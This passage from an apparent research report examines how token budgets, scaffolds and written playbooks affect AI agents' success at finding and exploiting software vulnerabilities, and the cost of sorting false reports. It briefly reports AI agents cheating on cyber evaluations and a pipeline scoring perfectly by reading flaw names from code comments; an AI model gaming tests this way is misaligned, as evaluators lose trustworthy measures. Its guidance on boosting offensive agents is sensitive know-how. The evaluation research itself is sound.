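| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

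On the capture-the-flag tasks, the curves of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. However, the test for "rising" is easy to pass, because each model made 355 runs and two successes in the second half of the token budget were enough to put g above 1. The finding shows that no model had stopped improving, but not that all of them would gain much from a larger cap.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Extra tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, where every model had plateaued within the usual 16,000.

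McFadyen and colleagues suggest that compute helps most when a model can use it to search, run tools and check its work. This would explain the weak gains on HealthBench, which gives the model no tools. It is also a reason to expect longer runs to help an agent find bugs when it can run the program, but the study did not test that.

Newer models used the extra tokens mainly to solve harder tasks and to succeed more consistently. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the fitted trend puts the newest model's chance of solving a task of average difficulty in at least two runs 49 percentage points above the oldest's. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve in at least two runs, the trend implies that the newest model needed about 40 percent as many output tokens as the oldest. Newer models can therefore need fewer tokens on easy tasks but still need larger budgets to reach their best results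 on hard ones.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

The results for large budgets are less encouraging in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). Ruiloba Portilla compared the best scores at different token counts on general benchmarks and found that, among models from every release period, extra tokens helped less and less until scores plateaued. Newer models could generally use more tokens before reaching that plateau. His curves combine different models, so they do not show how a larger budget affects a single model.

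### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared depth with breadth at equal total compute. They estimated how often one run with the full token budget would succeed, and how often at least one of ten runs would succeed with a tenth of that budget each.

| Benchmark | Total budget, in tokens | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
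| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten short runs did only slightly better on the three interactive benchmarks, in which the agent uses tools and keeps access to its earlier work. The FrontierMath difference of 2.8 points is too small to mean much, since it equals about a third of one task in a set of 12. The gains on the two question-answering benchmarks are much larger, but a user would get the full benefit only if they could recognize the best of the ten answers.

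On the interactive benchmarks, ten runs sharing a token budget did better than one run using all of it only when the budget was near the top of the tested range. The ten runs began to do better at a total of between 5 million and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and between 23 million and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each of the ten runs ended too early.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget into short runs. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. A benchmark that allows these models many short attempts could still understate what they would achieve in one long attempt.

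The comparison left out the security tasks because AISI had collected those results separately under a slightly different protocol. It is therefore unknown whether 50 million tokens would produce better results on those tasks as one run or as ten runs of 5 million.

More short runs might also have solved some of the tasks that were solved only after 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues list that study as having made ten runs per task. If all ten runs on a task had failed to solve it within 10 million tokens, the success rate at that budget could still have been as high as 31 percent.

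The best split for finding unknown bugs is even less certain. Searching each file in a codebase separately favors many short runs, while flaws that span several files or take many experiments to trigger favor fewer, longer ones. A network attack such as "The Last Ones" is a poor guide because each step depends on access gained in earlier steps, so a fresh run would have to start from the beginning.

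### From flags to unknown bugs

In both sets of security results, the agent received automatic feedback when it had succeeded. This feedback may have helped it use a long run well by showing when to keep looking. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points with such feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, however, McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. They could not measure its effect on the security tasks because every run of those tasks included it.

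A crash detector gives a similar signal in a search for memory-safety bugs, but when no crash occurs, the agent still can't tell whether the file contains a bug. Unlike a capture-the-flag task, which always has a solution, real code may have no vulnerability for a longer run to find.

The ranges also differ from real networks in that they have no active defenders, do not penalize an agent for setting off alarms, and include a path to the target that their designers built in. Progress on them is evidence that models can sustain a long attack on a weakly defended network, which is a different skill from finding a new flaw in well-tested code.

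Cheating is another possible problem. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run gives an agent more time to find either a legitimate solution or a shortcut, so evaluators need to check late successes before crediting them to the larger budget.

AISI notes that METR's results point to weaker scaling at high token budgets on some software tasks, so the gains may not extend to all programming work. Finding bugs involves both reading code, as in software work, and repeated testing, as in the security tasks, so it isn't obvious which results are the better guide.

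Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to a field search. Its FrontierCyber test uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some challenges require finding a new vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days that the older model had missed. Astra's successful runs also cost much less, assuming the same price per token for both models. But Irregular does not give the run budgets or a capability curve, so we cannot tell how many more challenges either model would have solved with longer runs.

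### Choosing a run budget

Irregular proposed using cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, to judge whether a task is worth attempting. This figure depends on the budget for each run. A very low budget stops almost every run before it can succeed, so the cost of many failed runs is divided among few successes. A very high budget wastes money on runs that have already gone wrong.

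In a hypothetical task, a user makes 100 runs at $1 per million tokens, a little more than the Opus models cost on AISI's range. One run succeeds after 2 million tokens, another 11 after 7 million, 8 after 16 million and 2 after 40 million. Each run stops when it succeeds or reaches the cap.

| Cap per run, in tokens | Successes | Cost of all runs | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
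|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| 10 million | 12 | $959 | $80 | $65 |
| 25 million | 20 | $2,207 | $110 | $156 |
| 50 million | 22 | $4,187 | $190 | $990 |

The same calculation works for any capability curve if unsuccessful runs always continue to the cap. With c as the price per token, the cost per success at cap t is:

cost per success = c · ∫₀ᵗ (1 − S(u)) du / S(t)

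The integral is the average number of tokens per run, because only runs that have not yet succeeded keep using tokens. Raising the cap reduces the number of tokens used per success as long as the extra tokens produce more successes per token than the earlier ones did. AISI and Irregular both found that, on their difficult tasks, tokens per success fell and then rose as the cap increased, as expected.

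The cap that needs the least compute per success suits someone who wants one success and can make as many runs as necessary, but it is a poor choice for measuring the most a model can do. Of the four caps in the example, that cap is 10 million tokens, yet raising it to 50 million nearly doubles the success rate. An average over many tasks can be even more misleading, because the easy tasks supply most of the successes. A cap that minimizes average compute per success could leave the hardest tasks with no successes.

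For this reason, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets". The idea is to raise the cap until the model stops solving harder tasks. Below that budget, a failure is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task. The budget depends on both the tasks and the model, so evaluators would have to recheck it as models improve. It could also be very large. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research organization Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

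Evaluators can save some compute by making fewer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public tests of mathematics, science and writing, it cut the planned runs by 57 to 97 percent with little change in the scores. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, because a single rare success may be the result that matters. The savings would probably be smaller in a search for hard bugs, where such low rates are common.

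## Scaffolding and how much of a result it explains

A run's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, whatever the budget. Researchers separate their effects by running the same model in different scaffolds. The scaffold mattered more than the choice of model in some of these experiments and much less in others.

### What a scaffold does

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on agents for vulnerability discovery, describes an agent as a model with tools and memory. A scaffold supplies the tools and memory and can also serve three other functions.

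Scaffolding can control what the model reads. o3's success rate fell when Heelan gave it more code at once, and other users describe similar problems. *Needle in the haystack*, devansh's blog post about vulnerability research, reports that models often did better when the relevant lines were near the beginning or end of the input than in the middle.

Finding the right code also takes up a large share of the tokens agents use. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) analyzed 200 agent runs on CyberGym tasks and classified about 33,000 model requests by purpose. Locating and understanding code used 43.1 percent of the tokens, and reasoning about a suspected flaw and how to trigger it used another 17.3 percent. The total of 60.4 percent is more reliable than the split, because an early version of the classification put the two shares at 55.8 and 4.8 percent before a review moved thousands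 of requests from one category to the other.

A scaffold can also give the model tools for searching files, building the program and running it. In 38 of the 200 runs, Lu and Chen saw no sign that the agent ever received the result of running a test input, and all 38 failed. The lack of testing may have caused some of these failures, but some agents may never have reached a test because they were already on the wrong track.

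The scaffold's third function is to manage memory. When a run outgrows the context window, the scaffold controls what is kept by compacting the context, saving notes or deleting the oldest material.

Some scaffolds divide the work among several agents. *MLLA*, by Team Atlanta from DARPA's competition, describes a system whose agents have fixed roles. One tracks where each function is and what it depends on, and another searches the project for places where an attack could start. Anthropic's field campaigns divide the work more simply, by starting separate runs from different files.

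Finally, a scaffold can check the output with a crash detector or a second model, which helps the user pick out the successful runs.

The instructions given to the model affect all of these jobs. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates those instructions from the rest of the scaffold, using "harness" for the software that runs the agent and "playbook" for the written procedure it follows to audit code. This report uses "scaffold" to cover both.

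The table orders some systems roughly by how much of the work the scaffold does. OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode are general coding agents.

| System | Who or what selects the code | What the model can do | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan's query loop | Heelan | Give one written answer | None; the same query repeats |
| Lee and Brumley's runner for ExploitBench | The model | Use six tools, including one that runs commands | One agent |
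| Codex or OpenCode | The model | Use similar tools in a longer, managed session | One agent, with optional helpers |
| Coding agent with a playbook | The model, following a written procedure | Use the same tools | One coordinating agent, with optional helpers |
| noperator's *slice* | CodeQL, then a small model | Answer short queries | A fixed series of filters |
| Team Atlanta's pipeline | Specialized agents | Ask other agents about the code | Several agents with fixed roles |

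A system further down the table is not necessarily better. For example, noperator's filters would probably have discarded the logoff bug that Heelan's simple loop found.

### The same model in several scaffolds

SWE-Test provides the widest comparison. Its tasks require an agent to write an input that reaches a chosen branch of a program. Shi and colleagues ran five models in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold that none of the models' developers made. They also ran two of the models in the coding agents made by those models' developers. The table gives the success rates when the agent received feedback on its progress.

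| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Developer's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |

The five models averaged 33 percent in Claude Code and 7 percent in Terminus 2. That 26-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in either scaffold. Both scaffolds are off-the-shelf products, so an evaluator could use either and describe it as standard elicitation.

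How much the scaffold helped also depended on the model. Moving from Terminus 2 to Claude Code added 14 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 32 for GLM-5.2, which reversed their ranking.

The results also suggest that a model does not always do best in its own developer's agent. Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max each did more than twice as well in Claude Code, a competitor's agent. With 60 tasks and one run per task, the exact ratios are uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce gaps this wide.

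Some of the figures for Terminus 2 are based on few runs. Shi and colleagues exclude runs that received no score. They report one success for Kimi-K2.6 in Terminus 2, a rate of 3.7 percent, which implies that only 27 of the 60 runs counted. If the excluded runs failed because of technical faults, the low rate may partly reflect an unreliable set-up.

Kimi-K2.6 also succeeded more often in the scaffold where it was less active. It made a median of about 243 tool calls and asked for feedback about 26 times per run in Terminus 2, compared with 68 tool calls and four feedback requests in its developer's agent. The same budget of turns or tool calls can therefore lead to very different amounts of progress in different scaffolds.

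Shi and colleagues also varied the reasoning setting for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. With feedback, the success rate was 25.0 percent at low effort, 28.3 percent at medium and 38.3 percent at high. Without feedback, the rates were 6.7, 3.3 and 18.3 percent. High effort did best in both conditions, although chance could explain much of either gain. Changing the scaffold had a larger effect, raising the same model's success rate from 1.7 to 23.3 percent.

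Lu and Chen come closer to testing discovery than SWE-Test does. They gave agents a CyberGym program and the entry point through which test inputs reach its code, but no description of the flaw. Any crash counted as a success. They ran three scaffolds with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same ten tasks, with one run per task.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
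| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench's agent | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Ten runs of Cybench's agent cost as much as about 57 runs of OpenCode. A poor scaffold can therefore lower the result both by making each run less likely to succeed and by leaving money for fewer runs. Lu and Chen suspect that the two weaker scaffolds lose useful context because they simply cut off old history, but the three scaffolds differ in too many ways to confirm this. Ten tasks are also too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

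Adding software to an agent did not reliably improve it. Lu and Chen tried four published add-ons with the three scaffolds and with Codex running GPT-5.5. One add-on shortens the history, another suggests likely flaws, a third reports which code a test reached, and the fourth maps the calls between functions. In 160 comparisons with the same agent and task, the add-on turned a failure into a success 14 times and a success into a failure 21 times. Repeating the original runs unchanged would also have altered some outcomes, so these figures are not evidence that the add-ons made the agents worse. The agent succeeded both times and cost less with the add-on in only 39 comparisons.

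The same add-on could help one agent and not another. With an add-on that reports which code a test reached, Codex's successes rose from eight to ten, while EnIGMA's fell from five to three. Lu and Chen then built their own tool, which records links between the input and the conditions that would make an operation unsafe. On 20 tasks, it cut costs by 18.0 percent for Codex and 23.7 percent for OpenCode without reducing successes. That saving is useful in a large campaign, but it is small compared with the difference between OpenCode and the two weaker scaffolds.

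### Coaching and a vendor's agent on ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley first tested nine models on ExploitBench's 41 V8 flaws in a plain runner that gave each model the same tools and prompt and did not manage the context. They then repeated the test with coaching, in which the runner sent the agent a message if it had not submitted an attempt for fifty turns, had used three-quarters of its 300 turns, or stopped early. They also replaced the runner with Codex, but only for GPT-5.5.

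For each stage, the table shows the number of flaws on which a model reached that stage in at least one of three runs. "Limited memory control" means some control over memory within V8's sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised engine from reaching the rest of the program's memory.

| Model and scaffold | Triggered the flaw | Limited memory control | Full code execution | Average cost per run |
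|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain | 27 | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 23 | 16 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | $20 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, plain | 37 | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 16 | $299 |

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 and appears to have hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reached limited memory control on 16 flaws to GPT-5.5's 13 in the plain test, but GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 8 in the coached test. However, Gemini's coached runs also had about three times as many connection failures that ended a run early, so coaching may not explain all of Gemini's drop. Coaching changed little for the Anthropic models, and Mythos Preview's drop from 18 to 16 could easily be chance.

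With Codex, GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on one of the 41 flaws. In the plain runner, one run on the same flaw had already achieved every other capability on the scale. Codex's larger advantage was cost. A run cost $10 instead of $51, so the same budget pays for five times as many runs, though Lee and Brumley did not test whether the extra runs would have produced more exploits.

Lee and Brumley conclude that the model matters far more than the scaffold here, since Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 flaws in the plain runner. That conclusion is sound for the scaffolds they tested, but none of them was built for exploiting V8. It also depends on which stage of exploitation is counted. The scaffold changed the number of flaws reaching full code execution by one. For GPT-5.5, it changed the number reaching limited memory control by seven to nine, more than the gap between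 most of the stronger public models.

The choice of models and scaffolds explains the contrast with SWE-Test. Shi and colleagues compared similar models in very unequal scaffolds, while Lee and Brumley compared very unequal models in reasonably capable scaffolds. How much of a result the scaffold explains depends on the range of models and scaffolds tested.

### A playbook that agents wrote for themselves

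The experiments so far change the software, but Wang, Ng and colleagues kept both the model and the software fixed and changed only the written procedure. Their system, EvoHunt, starts with an empty playbook. One agent searches a program for flaws, another compares its findings with the published answer, and a third edits the playbook in response to the mistakes. A revision replaces the current version only if it scores better on a new batch of programs.

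The playbooks were developed on 813 published flaws from 2023 to 2025 and grew to 1,616 and 2,177 lines. Wang, Ng and colleagues then froze them and tested whether the agents could rediscover 371 flaws published from January to April 2026. The agents received the source code with no hint about the flaw and were not allowed to look up published reports. Most of the flaws were in web and application software, including path traversal, which gives access to files outside the intended folder, and SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query.

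| Agent | Playbook | Target flaws found, of 371 | Found with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Empty | 6 (1.6%) | 4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Evolved | 23 (6.2%) | 23 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.1 | Empty | 36 (9.7%) | 18 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.1 | Evolved | 42 (11.3%) | 31 |
| OpenAI's Codex Security product | None | 34 (9.2%) | 13 |

The playbook increased GPT-5.4's working exploits almost sixfold, from 4 to 23, and the number of target flaws it found just under fourfold. Part of the gain may also come from better reporting, because a finding could count only if a judge, itself a GPT-5.4 model, rated it as high or critical in severity on the agent's evidence. Without a playbook, 34 of the agent's 317 findings met that standard, compared with 120 of 442 with one. Wang, Ng and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the quality of the findings rather than to the agent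 learning to look in new places.

GPT-5.4 also started from a very low base. Even with its evolved playbook, it found fewer target flaws than GLM-5.1 did with an empty one. GLM-5.1's evolved playbook raised its count only from 36 to 42, a difference that chance could produce about half the time if the true rates were equal. Its working exploits rose from 18 to 31, which is stronger evidence that the playbook helped.

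Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* leads with rates of 11.3 percent against 9.2 percent for Codex Security, a difference of only eight flaws. This difference is little evidence that the playbook helped, because GLM-5.1 was already slightly ahead without one. GLM-5.1 may also have seen a few of the flaws in training, since its training data ran into January 2026, the first month of the test. The lead in working exploits, 31 to 13, is harder to attribute to chance. But Codex Security is a separate product with its own workflow, so the comparison cannot show which part of either system made the difference.

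According to Help Net Security, the playbook that GPT-5.4 wrote requires a reproduced exploit before the agent reports anything, and a sample of its findings contained no false alarms. The playbook that GLM-5.1 wrote contains more than thirty instructions to keep looking, and it produced more findings but left more for a person to sort through. Each playbook came from a single process of revision, so another attempt with the same model might have produced different instructions or worked less well.

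The preparation took a month and cost about $1,400. The researchers used subscription accounts, and paying per token might have cost more. The total comes to less than $4 for each of the 371 programs, but someone with a single target would have to pay all of it. A benchmark that counts only the money spent during its own runs would leave out this kind of preparation.

### What eight GPU-hours bought in 2025

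The Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, May 2025) examined how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small, fixed amount of compute and no outside help. It allowed eight hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centers. Within that budget, the agent's score on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, rose by more than 40 percent relative to its starting score.

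They considered five ways an attacker could spend the compute: making more runs, allowing more turns in each run, having the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, redesigning the steps the agent follows, and training the model on its own successful attempts. Rewriting prompts and redesigning steps change the scaffold, while training changes the model itself and so goes beyond elicitation.

Some of this compute is used before the attacker reaches the target, to train or redesign the agent on practice tasks. The improved agent can then work on many targets, whereas extra runs and turns must be repeated for each new one. Some targets do not allow repeated tries, so the attacker has to prepare in advance. A login page, for example, may lock an account after several failures. Someone searching a private copy of open-source code can reset it as often as they like, so all five options remain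 available.

Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier benchmarks and company evaluations, and none tested prompt rewriting, self-training or workflow redesign. Several used repeated runs, including OpenAI's tests of o3 with 12 tries and Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30. Published scores from that time could therefore reflect a fair amount of repetition but very little adaptation of the agent.

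The 40 percent figure should not be applied to current models. Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, which newer models have long overtaken, and measured the gain on 36 puzzles from a high-school competition. A stronger model might solve nearly all of them at the start, leaving almost no room for improvement. The puzzles also have definite answers, so an agent can learn from its attempts more easily than it could when searching for unknown flaws.

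*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentFlow, which searches for better scaffolds by automatically revising the arrangement of agents around a model. Using an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters (those used for each token), AgentFlow found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. The work used 192 GPUs for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, some 4,000 times the budget in the Princeton study. The result is good evidence that a model outside the most expensive class can find serious flaws in a well-secured system, but it does not show how many a simpler scaffold would have found with the same compute.

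### Small models and Mythos Preview's bugs

The dispute over Mythos Preview's bugs is largely about how to divide the credit between the model and the scaffold. In Fort's test for AISLE, the small models received the relevant code and hints. Critics reply that choosing the code is most of the search.

The disagreement is easier to see if we split the chance that a run produces a confirmed find into steps:

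chance of a confirmed find = s × r × v

Here s is the chance that the scaffold gives the model the flawed code with enough context, r is the chance that the model then recognizes the flaw, and v is the chance that the correct report survives checking. Fort's original test set s to 1 and measured r, with hints that gave the models some help. A high r under those conditions shows that small models can follow the reasoning behind some difficult bugs, but it doesn't cover the rest of the search.

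AISLE's supporters can answer part of the objection well by pointing out that a program can feed every function to a cheap model in turn, so nobody has to know where to look. For flaws that fit within one function and its surroundings, s could then be close to 1. The remaining difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a project has 20,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model recognizes the flaw 90 percent of the time but also flags 5 percent of sound functions. It would produce about 1,000 false reports for one correct one. If it flagged only 0.1 percent of sound functions, it would produce about 20 false reports. Testing a model only on flawed code doesn't measure how often it flags sound code.

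AISLE's later scanner addresses the criticism more directly because, by the company's account, it found the FreeBSD flaw without being directed to the relevant code. But the company built the scanner after the flaw was public. Even if nobody tuned the scanner to that flaw, one well-known example cannot show how often the scanner would find others.

Riegler and colleagues show that a tuned system can be misleading. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched it with a pipeline built around a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The full pipeline found all nine. When they removed the hand-written search patterns, the prepared test inputs and the software that corrected the model's labels, the same model triggered none and pointed to the right line for only two. In the full pipeline, the patterns and prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine finds, and the one find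 credited to the model's own reading duplicated another component's work.

They had revised the pipeline repeatedly against those nine flaws, so they do not present the perfect score as an estimate of how it would perform elsewhere. An early version reached 100 percent by reading the names of the flaws from comments in the code. Their model is also smaller than those AISLE tested. The experiment shows that a scaffold can account for nearly all of a "small model" result, but not that it did so in AISLE's case.

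EvoHunt provides some independent evidence that small models can find flaws in whole programs without anyone pointing them to the relevant code. Wang, Ng and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters, close in size to the smallest that AISLE's scanner used. With an empty playbook, it found 4 of the 371 target flaws. With a playbook written by GLM-5.1 and a short supplement fitted to the smaller model, it found 17. GLM-5.1, a much larger model, found 36 in the same software without a playbook, about twice as many. The written procedure thus closed about 40 percent of the gap between the two models' results without a playbook.

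An experiment to settle the dispute would have to run small and large models in both a plain scaffold and an elaborate one, on whole programs and without hints. Comparing only a small model in an elaborate scaffold with a large model in a plain one would change two things at once, as noperator's test did. The flaws should become public only after the models have finished training and the designers have frozen the scaffolds. Testing patched copies of the same programs would show which models report a flaw even after it has been fixed.

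The experiment would also need equal total budgets, including the time people spend checking reports. Giving each model the same number of runs would favor the large model, and leaving out checking time would favor the small one. It would need many more flaws than the handful Anthropic showcased. If one combination finds 20 percent of the flaws and another finds 40 percent, with one run per flaw, about 80 flaws per combination would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

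## Telling real vulnerabilities from false reports

That experiment would have to include the time spent checking reports, because a correct report doesn't help a user who overlooks it. Pass@k doesn't account for this, since it counts a success even if nobody can tell which run was right.

In Heelan's first test, o3 described the Kerberos bug in 8 runs and produced 28 false reports. A benchmark can check reports against an answer key, and some protocols tell the model when it has succeeded. A user searching for unknown bugs would have 36 plausible reports and no answer key, so extra runs help only if a person or program can identify the true ones.

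Precision is the share of reports that are true. In Heelan's experiment it was 22 percent, or 8 of 36 reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) puts the experiment's false-positive rate at about 28 percent because it divides the false reports by the number of runs instead of the number of reports. Of the reports that someone had to read, 78 percent were false.

### The cost of reading reports

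If an expert needs half an hour to read each report, the average reading time per true report is half an hour divided by the precision. That is 2¼ hours at 22 percent precision, and 25 hours if one report in 50 is true, which is roughly Heelan's ratio for the longer input. Reading every report from his first test would take 18 hours and yield only one bug, because all eight true reports described the same one. A reader who took the reports in random order and stopped at the first true one would need about two hours on average.

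More runs usually lower precision. Take the hypothetical set of 100 bugs used earlier to explain pass@k, a few of them easy and most of them hard. Suppose each pass also produces 23 false reports that no other pass repeats. The first pass then has o3's precision of 22 percent. The table counts each bug once, as if software had already merged the duplicates.

| Passes | Bugs found | False reports | Precision | Hours of reading | Hours for each additional bug |
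|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 23 | 22% | 15 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 22.6 | 230 | 9% | 126 | 7 |
| 100 | 45.5 | 2,300 | 1.9% | 1,173 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 77.9 | 23,000 | 0.3% | 11,539 | 320 |

A thousand passes at $20 each, about the average price of a run in Anthropic's OpenBSD search, would cost $20,000. Paying reviewers $72 an hour to read the reports would cost about $830,000, so a user would run out of reviewers long before running out of money for tokens.

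In practice, some false reports recur, so their number grows more slowly than this. The counts in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* allow a rough estimate of that growth. Across its five model configurations, one round of scans produced an average of 71 reports that were not on Snyk's list of known flaws. Five rounds produced 161 different ones, an increase of 127 percent, though some of these were real flaws. Over the same five rounds, the number of known flaws found rose by only between 3 and 14 percent.

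Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* gives a widely repeated example of the cost of sorting real vulnerabilities from false reports. The company ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 over an application of 1.8 million lines. After seven hours and $315 in model charges, it had 3,560 findings. It estimated that sorting them would cost about $128,000, at half an hour per finding and $72 an hour.

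Contrast Security sells a competing product that monitors running applications, and its post recommends that approach. The $128,000 is also a projection, since the company does not report reading all 3,560 findings. It describes two false findings that the scanner had rated critical and says the vast majority were noise, but it gives no precision figure. Reading only the 1,000 high-severity findings would cost $36,000 but would require trusting the model's ratings.

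The company also tried using a specialized agent for each class of flaw, which produced fewer and better reports. It estimated from a partial scan that covering the whole application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model charges, or $65,000 to $150,000 including review. If those estimates are right, this scaffold would mostly shift the cost from people to computation.

### Whether repeated reports deserve more trust

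One simple way to filter out false reports would be to keep only findings that appear in several runs. Contrast Security tested repeatability by scanning a 50,000-line application three times. Of roughly 35 different findings from Sonnet 4.6, only six (17 percent) appeared in all three scans. With an Opus model, the figure was 25 percent.

The scanner was more consistent than it seems from the 17 percent of findings that appeared in all three scans. About half appeared in only one scan, which leaves about a third that appeared in two, so the average finding appeared in about 56 percent of the scans. The company also reports 45 to 47 findings per scan, more than the roughly 35 it counts across all three. It may have merged similar findings before comparing them, but it does not explain the discrepancy.

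Independent studies also found substantial variation between scans, for example in the paired scans of a web gateway in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* and the ten scans of Pillow in *The History Is the Detector*. In the Pillow scans, the model gave the same verdict every time on 93 percent of 8,115 candidate locations. But each scan flagged fewer than 150 locations, so a small share of changed verdicts was enough to make the lists of findings differ considerably.

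*Agentic Security* (2026) mentions two customers who got different counts from repeated scans of unchanged code, and explains why making the model's choices less random cannot remove this variation. If two runs make the same choice at any one step with probability at most κ, they make the same choices at all L steps with probability at most κ^L. When κ is 99 percent, that limit is 37 percent after 100 steps and less than 0.005 percent after 1,000. The limit applies only to whole runs, and findings can match more often because two runs can take different routes to the same finding.

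How often a finding recurs across runs is a poor test of whether it is real. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, all 25 model runs on one small program reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the program had no database, only a stand-in function that printed the query. In another program, all 25 runs reported a similar but probably real flaw that Snyk's own scanner had missed.

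Most scans can also miss a real vulnerability. Researchers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in the version of Pillow that *The History Is the Detector* scanned, but only five reached the model as candidates. Ten scans together reported four of these five, while a typical scan reported just one. Accepting only findings that at least two runs report would lose much of the benefit of doing many runs. If each run has a 1 percent chance of finding a bug, a hundred runs have a 63 percent chance of reporting it at least once but only a 26 percent chance of reporting it at least twice.

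### Crash checks and the Firefox reports

A stronger verifier runs the program and demonstrates the fault. AddressSanitizer does this for memory errors. If it stops the program at a use-after-free, the invalid access happened, regardless of what the model wrote about it. A related tool, ThreadSanitizer, detects data races, in which two threads use the same memory without proper coordination. Mozilla's *Sanitizer* says ThreadSanitizer gives no false positives unless a program coordinates its threads in a way the tool does not support.

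Anthropic's search of Firefox shows how much such a check can help. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the bug by hand before sending it to Mozilla. By then, the model had found fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each case, and after scanning nearly 6,000 files, Anthropic had submitted 112 reports.

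Carlini and colleagues count all 112 reports as genuine bugs, which gives a 95 percent interval for precision of 97 to 100 percent. This precision was measured after the crash check, and Anthropic has not published how many suspected bugs the model discarded along the way. The result is therefore weak evidence of how precise a model would be if it only read code.

Only some genuine bugs are vulnerabilities. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla issued 22 CVE numbers, 14 of them for high-severity flaws. The other 90 or so reports concerned crashes and logic errors without security consequences. If each CVE number matches one report, precision was 100 percent for bugs but about 20 percent for vulnerabilities. Mozilla's engineers had to separate the vulnerabilities from the other bugs because the crash detector could not.

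A crash can also depend on conditions that an attacker would first have to create. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* notes that some of Mythos Preview's reports assume that an attacker has already taken over a browser process. The faults are real, but an attacker would need a second flaw to exploit them.

Automatic checks are less trustworthy when the model writes the test. In one of Agarwal's searches, a test appeared to confirm that the wolfSSL encryption library leaked secret data, but the test had detected its own calculation rather than anything the library did.

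### A second model's opinion

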